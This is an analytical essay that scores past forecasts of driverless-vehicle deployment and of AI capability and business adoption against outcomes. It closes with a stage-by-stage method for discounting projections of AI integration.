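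But Brooks thought that passengers wouldn't be able to choose their own pick-up and drop-off points before 2032. Waymo opened such a service to everyone in San Francisco in June 2024. Even if 2032 had been a central estimate, the ratio would be 0.46, which is proportionally a bigger error than most of the developers' errors in the other direction. A defender of Brooks could point out that Waymo's cars sometimes stop a short walk from the requested address and that remote staff help them, but 2032 still looks like a poor forecast.

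Steven Shladover, a transport engineer at Berkeley, wrote in 2016 that cars able to drive themselves in every situation wouldn't arrive until 2075. No company has such a car, so nobody can score the forecast yet. It could also prove correct even if every large city had robotaxis decades earlier, which makes it a poor guide to when the technology becomes useful.

### The position in late 2026

| Milestone | Reached |
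|---|---|
| First ride on public roads without a driver | October 2015 |
| First paid driverless service open to anyone | October 2020 |
| Service in ten American cities | Between February and September 2026 |
| 1 per cent of all American trips | Not reached |

The first driverless ride was a demonstration in Austin, where Steve Mahan, who is blind, rode alone in a Google car through ordinary traffic. The public could first pay for such a ride five years later, and Waymo took almost six more years to reach ten cities.

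Waymo now provides more than half a million rides a week (Nusca 2026, *What California regulators want from Waymo*). It operates in 15 American cities (Hong 2026, *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*) and has about 4,000 vehicles (Dimauro 2026, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*). In China, Baidu's driverless taxis were giving about half as many rides a week in late 2025.

The number of cities makes Waymo look more widespread than it is. *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026) cites Bloomberg's estimates of more than 1,200 cars in San Francisco and more than 900 in Los Angeles, but only about 50 each in Orlando and Houston. California had about 357,000 rides a week in September, roughly 70 per cent of the national total. Waymo opened its service in San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa to anyone with its app only on 14 October (*From the road*, Waymo, 2026).

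Waymo's half a million rides a week come to about 71,000 a day. Americans make very roughly a billion trips a day, so Waymo's share is under 0.01 per cent. At that rate, a year of Waymo rides would equal about 3 per cent of Lyft's total for 2024, three years after the target date in Zimmer's forecast.

Driverless freight is at a much earlier stage. *The State of Autonomous Trucks in 2026* (Paxton, 2026) reports that Aurora's trucks had covered 440,000 miles by June 2026, about what the country's tractor-trailers cover in a little over a minute. Kodiak, a competitor, had not yet launched long-haul operations in September but expected to by the end of the year (Heavy Duty Trucking, *Kodiak*, 2026).

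Aurora plans to have 200 driverless trucks by the end of 2026, bringing in about $80 million a year (CFi.CN's *Aurora二季巨亏2.7亿 自动驾驶卡车每英里定价曝光* (2026)). At its target price of about $2 a mile, each truck would have to drive 200,000 miles a year, or almost 550 miles a day. That is possible for a truck with no driver who needs rest, but Aurora's revenue in the second quarter was only $2 million. Truck supply looks like less of a problem, because the company fitting out the trucks aims to reach a rate of 1,000 a year by December (FleetOwner's *Aurora launches second-generation driverless trucks to expand autonomous freight* (2026)).

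### What took the time

Rare situations caused much of the delay between demonstration and service. Brin said in 2012 that Google's software made the human take over in construction zones. On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways after several of its cars drove into an active construction closure and another tried to get around police cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo had already paused its freeway rides in May after similar incidents and changed its system, but its cars kept entering construction zones. A company can choose a demonstration route that avoids roadworks, which is partly why a demonstration can come many years before a service.

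Proving that the cars are safe is slow because deaths are rare per mile driven. American drivers cause about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If *r* is the number of deaths per mile, a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have a chance of e^(−*rn*) of driving *n* miles without a death. That chance falls to 5 per cent when *n* is about 3 ÷ *r*, or 275 million miles. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation published this calculation in 2016. Ford planned to have about 30 test cars that year and was working to a five-year schedule. Thirty cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 42 years to cover the distance.

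Injuries are far more common than deaths, so a company can show a reduction in injuries much sooner. Waymo had driven more than 270 million miles without a driver by June 2026. It reports 82 per cent fewer crashes causing injury than comparable human drivers would have had, and 95 per cent fewer causing serious injury or death. These are Waymo's own comparisons, but the differences are large. Waymo's results didn't prevent the freeway ban, because a regulator can object to a specific dangerous behaviour whatever the average crash rate is.

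Permits explain less of the delay than developers sometimes suggest. The 2012 law required California to write its rules by January 2015, and the state didn't allow tests with nobody in the car until April 2018. But Waymo began in Arizona, which had hardly any such rules, and still wasn't ready to open a driverless service there until October 2020. Permits mattered more in San Francisco, where Waymo couldn't charge for driverless rides until August 2023.

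Waymo also has to map each city in detail before carrying passengers, which was a common reason for doubting that robotaxis could spread. Mapping no longer seems to be the main obstacle, since Waymo went from six metropolitan areas in February 2026 to 15 cities in October.

Waymo's driverless cars still need human help. In the third quarter of 2026, remote staff helped stopped cars in California 161,824 times, according to *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). That is about four times per 100 rides, or about once every 200 miles, and the rate per mile hadn't improved since the previous quarter. If that rate stays the same, Waymo will need more remote staff as its cars drive more miles, which limits the savings from removing the driver.

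Cost is the other obstacle to general use. The Alphabet division that includes Waymo lost $2.05 billion in the third quarter of 2026 on revenue of $372 million. Other businesses account for part of the loss, so Waymo's own figure isn't public. Waymo's newest vehicle has 13 cameras instead of 29, and Aurora expects its second-generation equipment to cost less than half as much as the first. But 47.9 per cent of Waymo's miles in California had no passenger, compared with 41.1 per cent a quarter earlier. (Human ride-hailing drivers also cover a lot of empty miles, about 39 per cent in the state in 2018.)

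### The suspension of Cruise

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her too and stopped. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later. The regulator said that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information, because the company had not made the dragging clear. Cruise later admitted giving federal investigators a false report.

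Cruise stopped driverless operations across the country and recalled 950 cars to change their software. In December 2024, GM gave up on robotaxis after spending more than $10 billion.

GM's 2019 target date had passed almost four years before the crash, so the crash can't explain the missed forecast, but it is the reason Cruise's ratio for service at scale will never have a final value. Waymo kept its permits and expanded, so the suspension set back the industry's schedule much less than GM's. Uber had also left the field after a crash. It had planned to buy up to 24,000 Volvos, according to The Robot Report, but one of its test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, and Uber sold its driverless business to Aurora two years later.

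### Wrong in date or wrong in kind?

Waymo's paid rides rose from about 50,000 a week in May 2024 to more than 400,000 a week in February 2026. It gave 15 million rides in 2025, more than three times as many as the year before and about three-quarters of all the rides it had ever given. An optimist could argue that the forecasts of the 2010s were wrong only about timing.

The taxi forecasts can be scored as right about the kind of service but too early about the date. Google, Ford and GM all expected companies to run fleets in cities before selling cars to individuals, and that is what happened. The same score doesn't fit the forecasts by Nissan, BMW and Volvo, which expected customers to own the cars. Waymo's cars depend on maps of particular cities, remote staff and depots, so a few more years of the same progress wouldn't necessarily produce a car that a family could buy and use anywhere.

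Even the taxi forecasts were wrong about the pace of expansion as well as the start date. In 2018, Waymo planned to start a service that year and have 20,000 Jaguars by 2022. The service did start in December 2018, but with employees at the wheel, and the driverless version came 22 months later. If expansion had then taken the planned four years, Waymo would have had 20,000 cars by about the end of 2024. It now hopes to have that many by the end of 2027, seven years after the driverless launch. It reportedly wants 8,000 by the end of 2026 (Stumpf (2026), in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*), which would mean doubling the fleet in about ten weeks.

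Growth has also slowed. From February to November 2026, weekly rides rose by roughly a quarter, although Waymo more than doubled the number of cities it served. California's total in September was 50 per cent higher than a year earlier, but its third-quarter total was 3 per cent below the second quarter's. Hubbard links the weak summer to the pause in freeway rides, so growth may recover once Waymo can use freeways again. The extra empty miles are harder to interpret, since Waymo may have more cars than customers or may be preparing new areas.

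### The larger error

The developers' forecasts were more wrong about general use than about first use. Google's first forecast for public access had a slippage ratio of 1.62. The best test of the same developer's forecasts for general use is the million trips a day that Jaguar and Waymo described in 2018. Four years after the cars were due, Waymo provides 7 per cent of that number. It will reach a million a day in the spring of 2029 if its rides triple every year, as they did in 2025, or in 2033 if they grow by 50 per cent a year, as in California. Those dates would put the slippage ratio between 2.3 and 3.2.

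A 1 per cent share of American trips, or ten million rides a day, is further off still. Waymo alone would reach it in about 2031 at the faster growth rate and 2039 at the slower one. Competitors could bring those dates forward, but the faster rate requires rides to triple every year, which no company has sustained for long.

Applying a single discount to every forecast would therefore have misled people, whatever its size. Multiplying the 2018 plan's timeline by 1.62 gives a million trips a day by November 2025, when Waymo was providing about 60,000. Multiplying Brin's five years by 3, which is closer to the factor needed for forecasts of general use, puts the first public service in September 2027, seven years after the public in Phoenix could first order a driverless ride.

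## Scoring AI companies' forecasts of deployment

AI companies publish dated forecasts much as carmakers did, and many of the dates have already passed because they were only months away. Capability forecasts cover what an AI system will be able to do, while integration forecasts cover how widely people will use it in real work and with what effect. The two need separate scores because a system can work years before many people rely on it, as with driverless taxis.

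### Fourteen forecasts

Every forecast in the table was on record before anyone knew the outcome. Each has a date that has passed or that events have overtaken, and each is specific enough for people to argue about the result. If a statement contained two forecasts, both are included. These criteria exclude vague remarks that people rediscovered only because they turned out well or badly. They can't correct for the extra attention that famous speakers' boldest remarks get, so the share of forecasts that came true isn't an estimate of how reliable AI forecasts are in general.

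The forecasters include the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton and the heads of three AI companies: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta. Gartner and Deloitte advise companies on technology. Gary Marcus is a prominent critic of the AI industry. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the 2022 panel, surveys experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments. The first four rows are capability forecasts and the rest are integration forecasts.

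| Forecaster | Forecast | Outcome | Effect of another reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton, 2016 | AI better than radiologists within five years, or perhaps ten | Not for the whole job | Closer to right for reading images alone |
| Expert panel, 2022 | 21–44% chance of the benchmark scores that AI reached by June 2025 | AI reached them | A low probability isn't a "no" |
| Same panel, 2022 | Gold-medal score at the mathematical olympiad in 2030 (experts) or 2035 (superforecasters) | July 2025 | None |
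| Altman, June 2025 | Systems that find "novel insights" in 2026 | Correct | Too easy, if results from 2025 already counted |
| US businesses, third quarter of 2023 | Share using AI up by more than a quarter in six months | Up 14% | None |
| Gartner, July 2024 | At least 30% of generative AI projects dropped after a trial by end of 2025 | Probably correct | The best evidence covers all AI projects |
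| Deloitte, November 2024 | 25% of companies with generative AI start trials of agents in 2025 | Exceeded | Narrow miss if only scaled-up use counts |
| Marcus, December 2024 | Agents unreliable in 2025 except in very narrow uses | Mostly correct | Wrong if coding isn't a narrow use |
| Altman, January 2025 | First agents "may" join the workforce and change companies' output in 2025 | Not in most companies | Correct if a few software firms are enough |
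| Software developers, early 2025 | AI cuts the time for their tasks by 24% | Tasks took 19% longer | Later tools probably did save time |
| Amodei, March 2025 | AI writes 90% of code by September 2025 | Wrong for the industry | Perhaps four months late at Anthropic |
| Amodei, March 2025 | AI "may" write essentially all code by March 2026 | No count supports it | "May" allows for failure |
| Zuckerberg, April 2025 | AI does "maybe half" the development of one project within a year | No score | "Development" has no unit |
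| US businesses, late 2025 | Over 20% using AI within six months | Just over 21% | None |

### Capability: too fast in 2016, too slow since

Hinton, whose research led to much of modern AI, made the radiology forecast at a conference in Toronto. The New Republic quotes a hedge that is usually omitted, "It might be 10 years". Even the 10-year limit has passed, and radiologists are still in demand. They earned $571,000 on average in 2025, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in Fortune. CNN's *This job has become the ultimate case study* cites an official projection that radiology employment will grow by 5 per cent from 2024 to 2034, compared with 3 per cent for all occupations.

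Hinton has since said that he stated the forecast too broadly and meant only image analysis. According to AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*, he now accepts that he was wrong about the timing but not the direction, and expects AI and radiologists to interpret most images together. A Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women supports that expectation for one kind of scan, mammograms. Radiologists who used AI found 29 per cent more cancers than those who didn't, with 44 per cent less reading work.

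Gans, an economist who was in the audience, separates Hinton's prediction from the advice to stop training radiologists. The advice also required a forecast of how hospitals would use the software, because it was sound only if they let software work alone, radiologists did little besides reading images, and the number of scans didn't grow much. An ageing population and higher demand for imaging worked against the last condition. The mistake affected students, and the New Republic's author, a young doctor, knows people who chose other careers because of such predictions.

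The 2022 panel erred in the opposite direction, by underestimating progress. Forecasting Research Institute (2025) reported that experts had given probabilities of 21.4, 25 and 43.5 per cent to the scores that AI systems later reached on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. Superforecasters had given lower probabilities. For the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school pupils, the panel's median dates give slippage ratios of roughly 0.4 for the experts and 0.2 for the superforecasters.

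Progress was faster again in 2026. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many benchmarks into one index, and the best score on it had been rising by about 14 points a year. *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November 2026 put Anthropic's new model, Claude Fable 5.2, at 174, five points above the previous record, a gain that would have taken about four months at the earlier rate.

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with the company's AI, Claude (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, 2026). The proof settled a question about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. It was written in 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*,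 2026). LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), part of the Forecasting Research Institute's regular survey, had asked 277 experts how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem. The Riemann hypothesis is one of these problems, and the proof came less than 15 months after that survey closed.

Altman's forecast of "novel insights" in 2026 was correct but not very daring. Google DeepMind had already announced new mathematical results from its AlphaEvolve system in May 2025, a month before Altman published the forecast.

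### Agents and code in 2025

AI agents carry out tasks with several steps, such as booking a trip or fixing a bug, instead of only answering questions. Altman wrote in January 2025 that the first agents might join the workforce that year and "materially change the output of companies". OpenAI's product chief, Kevin Weil, said ChatGPT would do tasks such as filling out paperwork and booking hotel rooms. OpenAI released agents that could attempt such tasks, but a year later Newport, in *Why Didn't AI "Join the Workforce" in 2025?*, treated Altman's broader forecast as a failure.

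Most of the evidence supports Newport. In October 2025 the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI published a test in which agents attempted 240 real freelance projects, including design, architecture and video work. The best agent completed 2.5 per cent of them to a standard a client would accept. Programming was the main exception, and the forecast looks better there. The words "first" and "may" make the forecast very hard to prove wrong, because one changed company would be enough to fulfil it. An investor who heard "2025 is the year of agents" would have expected much more than that.

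At the Council on Foreign Relations on 10 March 2025, Amodei said he expected AI to be writing 90 per cent of code in three to six months, which meant by September at the latest. In October, Google told investors that AI generated nearly half of its code. Google is one of the heaviest users of AI coding tools, so the industry as a whole can't plausibly have been at 90 per cent.

A more charitable reading limits the forecast to Anthropic, where Amodei could see the work. Seven months after the forecast, Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* concluded that it probably hadn't come true there either, although Amodei had by then suggested that it had. In January 2026 an Anthropic spokesperson told Fortune that AI wrote between 70 and 90 per cent of the company's code. If Anthropic first reached 90 per cent that month, the slippage ratio was about 1.8.

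Whether a forecast came true depends on what is counted as well as where. Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (March 2026) judged that AI might well be writing 90 per cent of all new lines of code, and that Amodei's main error was to oversimplify. This is an impression, since nobody had counted. The share of lines can also overstate the share of a programmer's work, because thousands of repetitive lines are easy to generate. The research group METR mentioned in February 2026 that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, wrote about 4 per cent of commits (saved sets of changes) on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code. That figure is a minimum for AI's share, since it covers only one product.

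Other executives expected less. *Tech leaders at Anthropic, IBM, and Meta warn that AI is coming* (Fore, 2025) describes their disagreement about the timing. IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, thought AI might write 20 to 30 per cent of code. He gave no date, so his forecast is not in the table, but Google passed that range within months. Zuckerberg used both "probably" and "maybe" in his forecast, as quoted in Michigan Public's *Tech CEOs say the era of 'code by AI' is here* (2025).

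### Trials with software developers

The share of code written by AI doesn't show whether AI saves time, so METR ran a randomised trial. From February to June 2025, 16 developers worked on 246 tasks in projects they had known for five years on average, according to the abstract in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*. METR randomly chose the tasks on which they could use AI tools. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24 per cent, and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20 per cent, but the tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 2 to 39 per cent.

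These were experts on large, mature projects, where an AI tool could help least. Other developers did better, even with older tools. Zheyuan Cui and colleagues analysed three experiments with 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company that gave a randomly chosen group access to GitHub's coding assistant. Those with access completed about 26 per cent more tasks, though the estimate is imprecise. But developers can also complete more tasks by splitting their work into smaller pieces, whereas METR measured time on tasks that the developers had defined in advance.

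METR began a follow-up in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks.

| Group | Change in time with AI | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Follow-up, returning developers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Follow-up, new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

The intervals for both follow-up estimates include zero effect. METR (2026) considers the results unreliable and thinks they probably understate the benefit of AI, because many developers no longer wanted to work without it. Some refused to take part, and 30 to 50 per cent of participants did not submit some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One said they avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, so developers gave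 up less money by refusing. Developers who ran several agents at once also had trouble saying how long each task took.

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), an outside analysis of the same data, estimated that AI sped up developers' work by 6 per cent overall and by 12 per cent on tasks where they had expected it to help substantially. So their expectations were somewhat informative, even though the original group had got the direction of the effect wrong.

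Developers' refusals to work without the tools are also evidence of integration, because people don't turn down paid work to keep using a tool they find useless. They don't prove that the tools save much time, since developers in the first trial liked a tool that was slowing them down. METR's trials don't cover the models released in 2026, so they are a poor measure of what current tools can do.

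### How many businesses use AI

The US Census Bureau asks a large sample of businesses every two weeks whether they have used AI recently. Other surveys ask different people different questions, with very different results:

| Measure | Period | Share |
|---|---|---|
| US businesses, AI used to produce goods or services | Mid-2025 | About 9% |
| US businesses, AI used in any function | November 2025 to January 2026 | 18% |
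| The same, weighted by number of employees | November 2025 to January 2026 | 32% |
| US businesses, AI used in any function | Second quarter of 2026 | Just over 21% |
| Individuals using generative AI for work | November 2025 | About 41% |

The first two rows differ because the survey question changed, not because adoption doubled in the second half of 2025. In November the Census Bureau stopped asking about AI use in "producing goods or services" and began asking about its use in any business function (Federal Reserve, 2026). The third row is higher because large firms use AI more, according to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026). The figure for individuals, from Allen (2026) in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, includes people whose employers may not know that they use a chatbot. In another survey, executives in four countries put the share of firms actively using AI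 at 69 per cent.

The most recent official figures show slow growth. The Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) puts the share of businesses using AI at 17 to 20 per cent between December 2025 and early May 2026. This measure counts a business that once asked a chatbot to write an advertisement the same as one that runs its accounts with agents, so AI use within businesses may be growing much faster than the share of businesses using it.

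The same survey asks businesses whether they expect to use AI in six months, so it is an unusually complete record of integration forecasts. In *AI Expectations and Outcomes*, Highfill and Samuels compared the answers with actual use from 2023 to 2026. Adoption was slower than businesses expected at first, then briefly faster, and has recently been close to expectations. The 2023 and late 2025 figures in the table of forecasts come from TechInformed.

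On average, the forecasts came within two percentage points of actual use, according to *Evaluating Predictions of AI Use and Actual Use*, a summary by the US Bureau of Economic Analysis. This is less impressive than it sounds, because only about 4 per cent of businesses used AI in autumn 2023, and a two-point error would have been half that total. The recent forecasts are good, but they look only six months ahead, and a manager may already have signed a contract for AI when making the forecast.

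The two consultancies also did fairly well. Deloitte expected a quarter of companies that use generative AI to start trials of agents in 2025. By the middle of that year, 23 per cent of respondents to a McKinsey survey said their organisations were scaling up at least one agent, and another 39 per cent were experimenting. Gartner expected companies to abandon at least 30 per cent of generative AI projects after a trial, and in a survey by S&P Global the average organisation had dropped 46 per cent of its AI trials. A company can start many trials and abandon nearly half, so both forecasts can be right. Both forecasts were also modest. Deloitte predicted only that companies would try agents, whereas Altman expected agents to change what companies produce.

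### Productivity and jobs

Nine in ten executives in the four-country survey said AI had not affected employment or productivity at their firm in the past three years. They expected it to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent and cut employment by 0.7 per cent over the next three. In a separate survey, 734 American financial executives estimated that AI raised labour productivity by an average of 1.8 per cent in 2025, and they expected the gain to reach 3.0 per cent in 2026. The two surveys conflict less than they seem to, because a few firms with large gains can raise an average. All these figures are managers' own estimates and may be wrong, as METR's developers were about even their own working time.

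Official statistics can't yet show whether these forecasts were accurate, because the national accounts have no separate line for AI. In *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA’s Industry Economic Accounts*, Highfill and Samuels found evidence that AI raises productivity, but the result weakened when they changed their assumptions about when AI became widespread. They also compared the reasons early adopters gave in 2019 for using AI with later results in their industries, and often found no clear link.

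The evidence on jobs is mixed. Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues found in American payroll records that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13 per cent relative to other workers since late 2022. That decline might have other causes, such as the end of the pandemic hiring boom in technology. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard followed 25,000 Danish workers until 2024, before most companies had AI agents, and found that AI had practically no effect on pay or hours.

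Anthropic has described a more extreme case in its own workforce. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026 interactive agents were working six hours for every hour worked by employees. *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that agents first overtook people in March. Engineers' commits rose fivefold in six months. The junior share of technical hires fell from 27 per cent in early 2025 to 9 per cent.

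Staff attention now limits output. In Claude sessions, agents are waiting for a person for 80 per cent of the elapsed time, and non-technical employees would need half their working week just to read what their agents write. The median employee spends 20 per cent more time in meetings than a year ago, partly because the company has grown. A fivefold rise in commits therefore doesn't mean that the amount of useful software has grown as much.

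Wilmers and colleagues suggest that Anthropic could be a leading indicator for the economy. Like the first site in a roadmap, it is better evidence of what agents can do in a favourable setting, because the company has reorganised its work around its own product and benefits when customers believe they will do the same. The study followed the same employees over time and found that their output rose as they adopted new tools, which is stronger evidence than a comparison between different people. But the tools weren't assigned at random, and employees may have adopted them just as they took on more work.

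### Data centres as a physical roadmap

AI companies also announce when they will open data centres, and outsiders can check these dates with satellite images, building permits and power contracts. In January 2026 Elon Musk announced that Colossus 2, his company xAI's data centre in Memphis, was the first one-gigawatt training cluster and would reach 1.5 gigawatts in April. In September Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* still listed it at 946 megawatts, which made it the largest in operation worldwide.

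Epoch's estimate covers only the computing equipment. Adding 10 to 40 per cent for cooling and other needs would bring the site's power draw to between 1.0 and 1.3 gigawatts. With these needs included, the first claim had probably come true by September, but the upgrade had not. The upgrade's slippage ratio was already above 2, counted from the January announcement. The delay was only a few months, and xAI built a site of this size remarkably fast.

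OpenAI's Stargate project has a longer schedule. In January 2025 OpenAI and its partners said they would invest $500 billion over four years, and they later set a goal of 10 gigawatts. The four years end two years from now. At the main site, in Abilene, Texas, the first two buildings were running by September 2025 and six more were under construction. The whole site was to have 1.2 gigawatts by mid-2026. Colossus 2 was the largest in September 2026, so Abilene must have had less than 946 megawatts of computing equipment then. But the 1.2 gigawatts includes cooling, so even the finished site might have had less than 946 megawatts of computing equipment, and the ranking can't be used to tell whether Abilene was late.

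For anyone scoring these announcements, power in operation is the number to record. A company can announce a gigawatt before it has the land.

### Forecasts that aren't due yet

In August 2026, Anthropic asked 10,980 American adults and 1,334 of its own staff mostly the same questions. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports the results, and *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026) summarizes that report in Korean.

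| Expectation for 2030 | US adults | Anthropic staff |
|---|---|---|
| AI able to make a Nobel-level discovery | 39% | 91% |
| Average share of own working time AI could cover | 28% | 75% |
| AI able to do at least 80% of own current work | 5% | Over half |
| Economic growth implied by the median answers | 5.4% | 17.1% |

The first three rows are capability forecasts, even the ones about people's own jobs, because the questions were about what AI will be able to do. The researchers produced the growth figures by running the answers through Anthropic's economic model. The American economy usually grows by 2 to 3 per cent a year, so even the public's answers imply about twice the normal rate. Probably few of the people who expect AI to cover 28 per cent of their working time have thought about what that would do to growth.

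Beliefs about how much time AI saves account for the largest part of the gap in growth. Among people who use AI at work, 59 per cent of the staff but only 26 per cent of the public say that it cuts some tasks to a quarter of the time or less. The staff may be right about their own work, since much of it is programming and they have the best tools. But these estimates may be unreliable, because METR's first trial found that people badly misjudged how much time AI saved them. The two groups agree more about the consequences. In both, people who expect AI to do more of their own work also expect higher unemployment, and the link is about equally strong.

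Economists expect much less growth. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, they predicted that AI would be far more capable by 2030 but that growth, productivity and employment would stay close to their historical trends. They gave exceptionally rapid progress a 14 per cent chance.

Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports an April and May 2026 survey that asked the institute's panel when AI would outperform nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 per cent of their useful tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert saw an 80 per cent chance of this before 2100 and, assuming it happens, expected it in 2050. The middle half of the experts' range runs from 2039 to 2065, and the superforecasters' median was 2047. This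 milestone is much harder to reach than the ones company leaders usually have in mind, because a single difficult occupation would be enough to delay it. The panel and company leaders therefore disagree less than their dates suggest.

One of the panel's short-term forecasts already looks too slow. METR measures how long a software task can be, in hours of expert human work, before an AI system's success rate drops below 80 per cent. On 20 April the record was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. Eighteen days later, on 8 May, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for Anthropic's Mythos model, which was more than four-fifths of the expected rise. However, Anthropic had announced the model in April, so part of what the experts took for future progress had already happened but METR hadn't yet measured it.

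### What forecasters gain and what they know

AI companies benefit when people expect AI to spread quickly. Investors pay more for their shares, researchers want to join, and customers are less inclined to wait. Amodei has given another reason for talking about fast progress: to make governments and workers prepare for it. That reason may be sincere, but it pushes the forecast in the same direction as the commercial motive, and an outsider can't separate the two.

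Companies gain from high expectations for the next few years, but too much excitement about next month's product can hurt them because the public can soon try it. Two weeks after publishing the forecast about agents, Altman told followers to cut their expectations a hundredfold, because rumours had spread that OpenAI was about to release something close to human-level AI. Fortune (2025) linked the rumours to hints from OpenAI employees.

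Some forecasters also benefit from predicting slow deployment. IBM sells services to companies with thousands of programmers, who might not want to hear that AI will write nearly all their code. A professional association has an interest in reassuring its members, and the reputation of a well-known critic like Marcus depends on the industry falling short. These incentives don't make their forecasts wrong, and Marcus's was one of the better ones in the table.

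Incentives can't explain every error. The developers in METR's study had nothing to sell, yet their forecast missed the result by 43 percentage points.

Company insiders know things that improve a capability forecast. They see models months before release, know how much computing power the next one will get, and can watch colleagues use the models. Their advantage is in predicting future capabilities, since Anthropic's staff and the public gave similar answers about what AI can already do. Inside knowledge probably helped Amodei with his March 2025 forecast. Anthropic had released a first version of Claude Code two weeks earlier, and its engineers were already using it.

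Working inside an AI company can also mislead people about what integration involves elsewhere. Anthropic's engineers can adopt a new tool in an afternoon, while a bank has to get it past its security and legal departments and connect it to software that may be decades old. The bank sees most of that work and AI companies don't. Businesses have recently predicted their own use of AI six months ahead to within about a percentage point, but nobody has yet collected their forecasts for five years ahead, the horizon on which AI companies are asking investors and governments to act.

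## Discounting a projection of AI integration

A projection that AI will do some kind of work by a certain date combines forecasts of several steps. The AI has to become good enough, someone has to build a product around it, lawyers and regulators have to accept it, and customers have to change how they work. Past forecasts of these steps missed by very different amounts, so it is better to discount each step separately and then add up the results.

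### Sorting the stages

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor divide the spread of AI into invention, product development, adoption and wider diffusion, and argue that each stage has its own speed limit. Scoring a company's projection requires a slightly different set of stages, because earlier roadmaps were often wrong about permission and benefits.

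| Stage | What has to happen | Past cases |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | The AI does the task well enough in tests | Slippage ratio of 0.2–0.4 for the mathematical olympiad, about 1.8 for AI-written code at Anthropic |
| Product | Software does the task with a customer's own files and systems | 1.57 for ERAM, the FAA's en route software |
| Permission | Security staff, lawyers and regulators accept it | About 2.4 for California's rules on tests with nobody in the car |
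| Adoption | The planned share of customers relies on it | 1.0 for ADS-B transmitters, 1.69 for positive train control, 2.3 for the first ERTMS target |
| Benefit | The saving appears in the accounts | 74 per cent shortfall for NextGen by 2018 |

A stage that requires many other things to change resembles air traffic control, while one that doesn't is more like a software update. In *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, Feigenbaum and Gross (2021) make this distinction between interdependent tasks and independent ones, which a machine can take over with few other changes. Hybrid seed corn and antibiotics both spread quickly, and neither required dramatic changes in farming or medical practice.

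Their main example of an interdependent task is connecting telephone calls. Automatic switches date from 1889, but AT&T, which dominated the American telephone business, installed its first dial telephones only in 1919 and replaced its last local operators in 1978. AT&T had plenty of capital and made its own equipment, so it didn't have to wait for a supplier. But the operators' work affected its billing, prices, accounting and customer service, so all of these had to change along with the switchboard.

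Automatic switching was also worthwhile mainly in big cities. A network with *n* subscribers has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 possible connections, which is 4,950 for 100 subscribers and about 5 billion for 100,000. Operators could handle the small network, so rural exchanges had little reason to switch. AT&T is an extreme case, and as a regulated monopoly it could wait. But Feigenbaum and Gross argue that regulation rewarded it for investing in equipment.

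AI tools also differ in how many other systems and people they have to work with. A bank that wants to flag suspicious payments can add an AI tool to the checks it already makes. A tool that settles car insurance claims has to work with the insurer's payment system, fraud team and lawyers, and with the garages that repair the cars.

### Adding up the stages

After sorting the stages, the forecaster uses the past cases each one most resembles to give it a central ratio of actual to planned time and a range around it. This applies reference class forecasting to parts of a plan instead of the whole. Multiplying each stage's planned months by its ratio and adding the results gives the new date.

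The main danger is counting a delay twice. Positive train control's ratio of 1.69 covers the whole programme, including the years the railroads spent developing the technology. A forecaster can apply a ratio like that to a whole plan or apply separate ratios to its stages, but doing both would count software delays twice. Using NextGen's benefit shortfall as a discount carries the same risk, since some of the benefits were missing in 2018 only because the equipment was late. A forecaster who has already moved the deployment date back therefore needs a smaller discount on the benefits.

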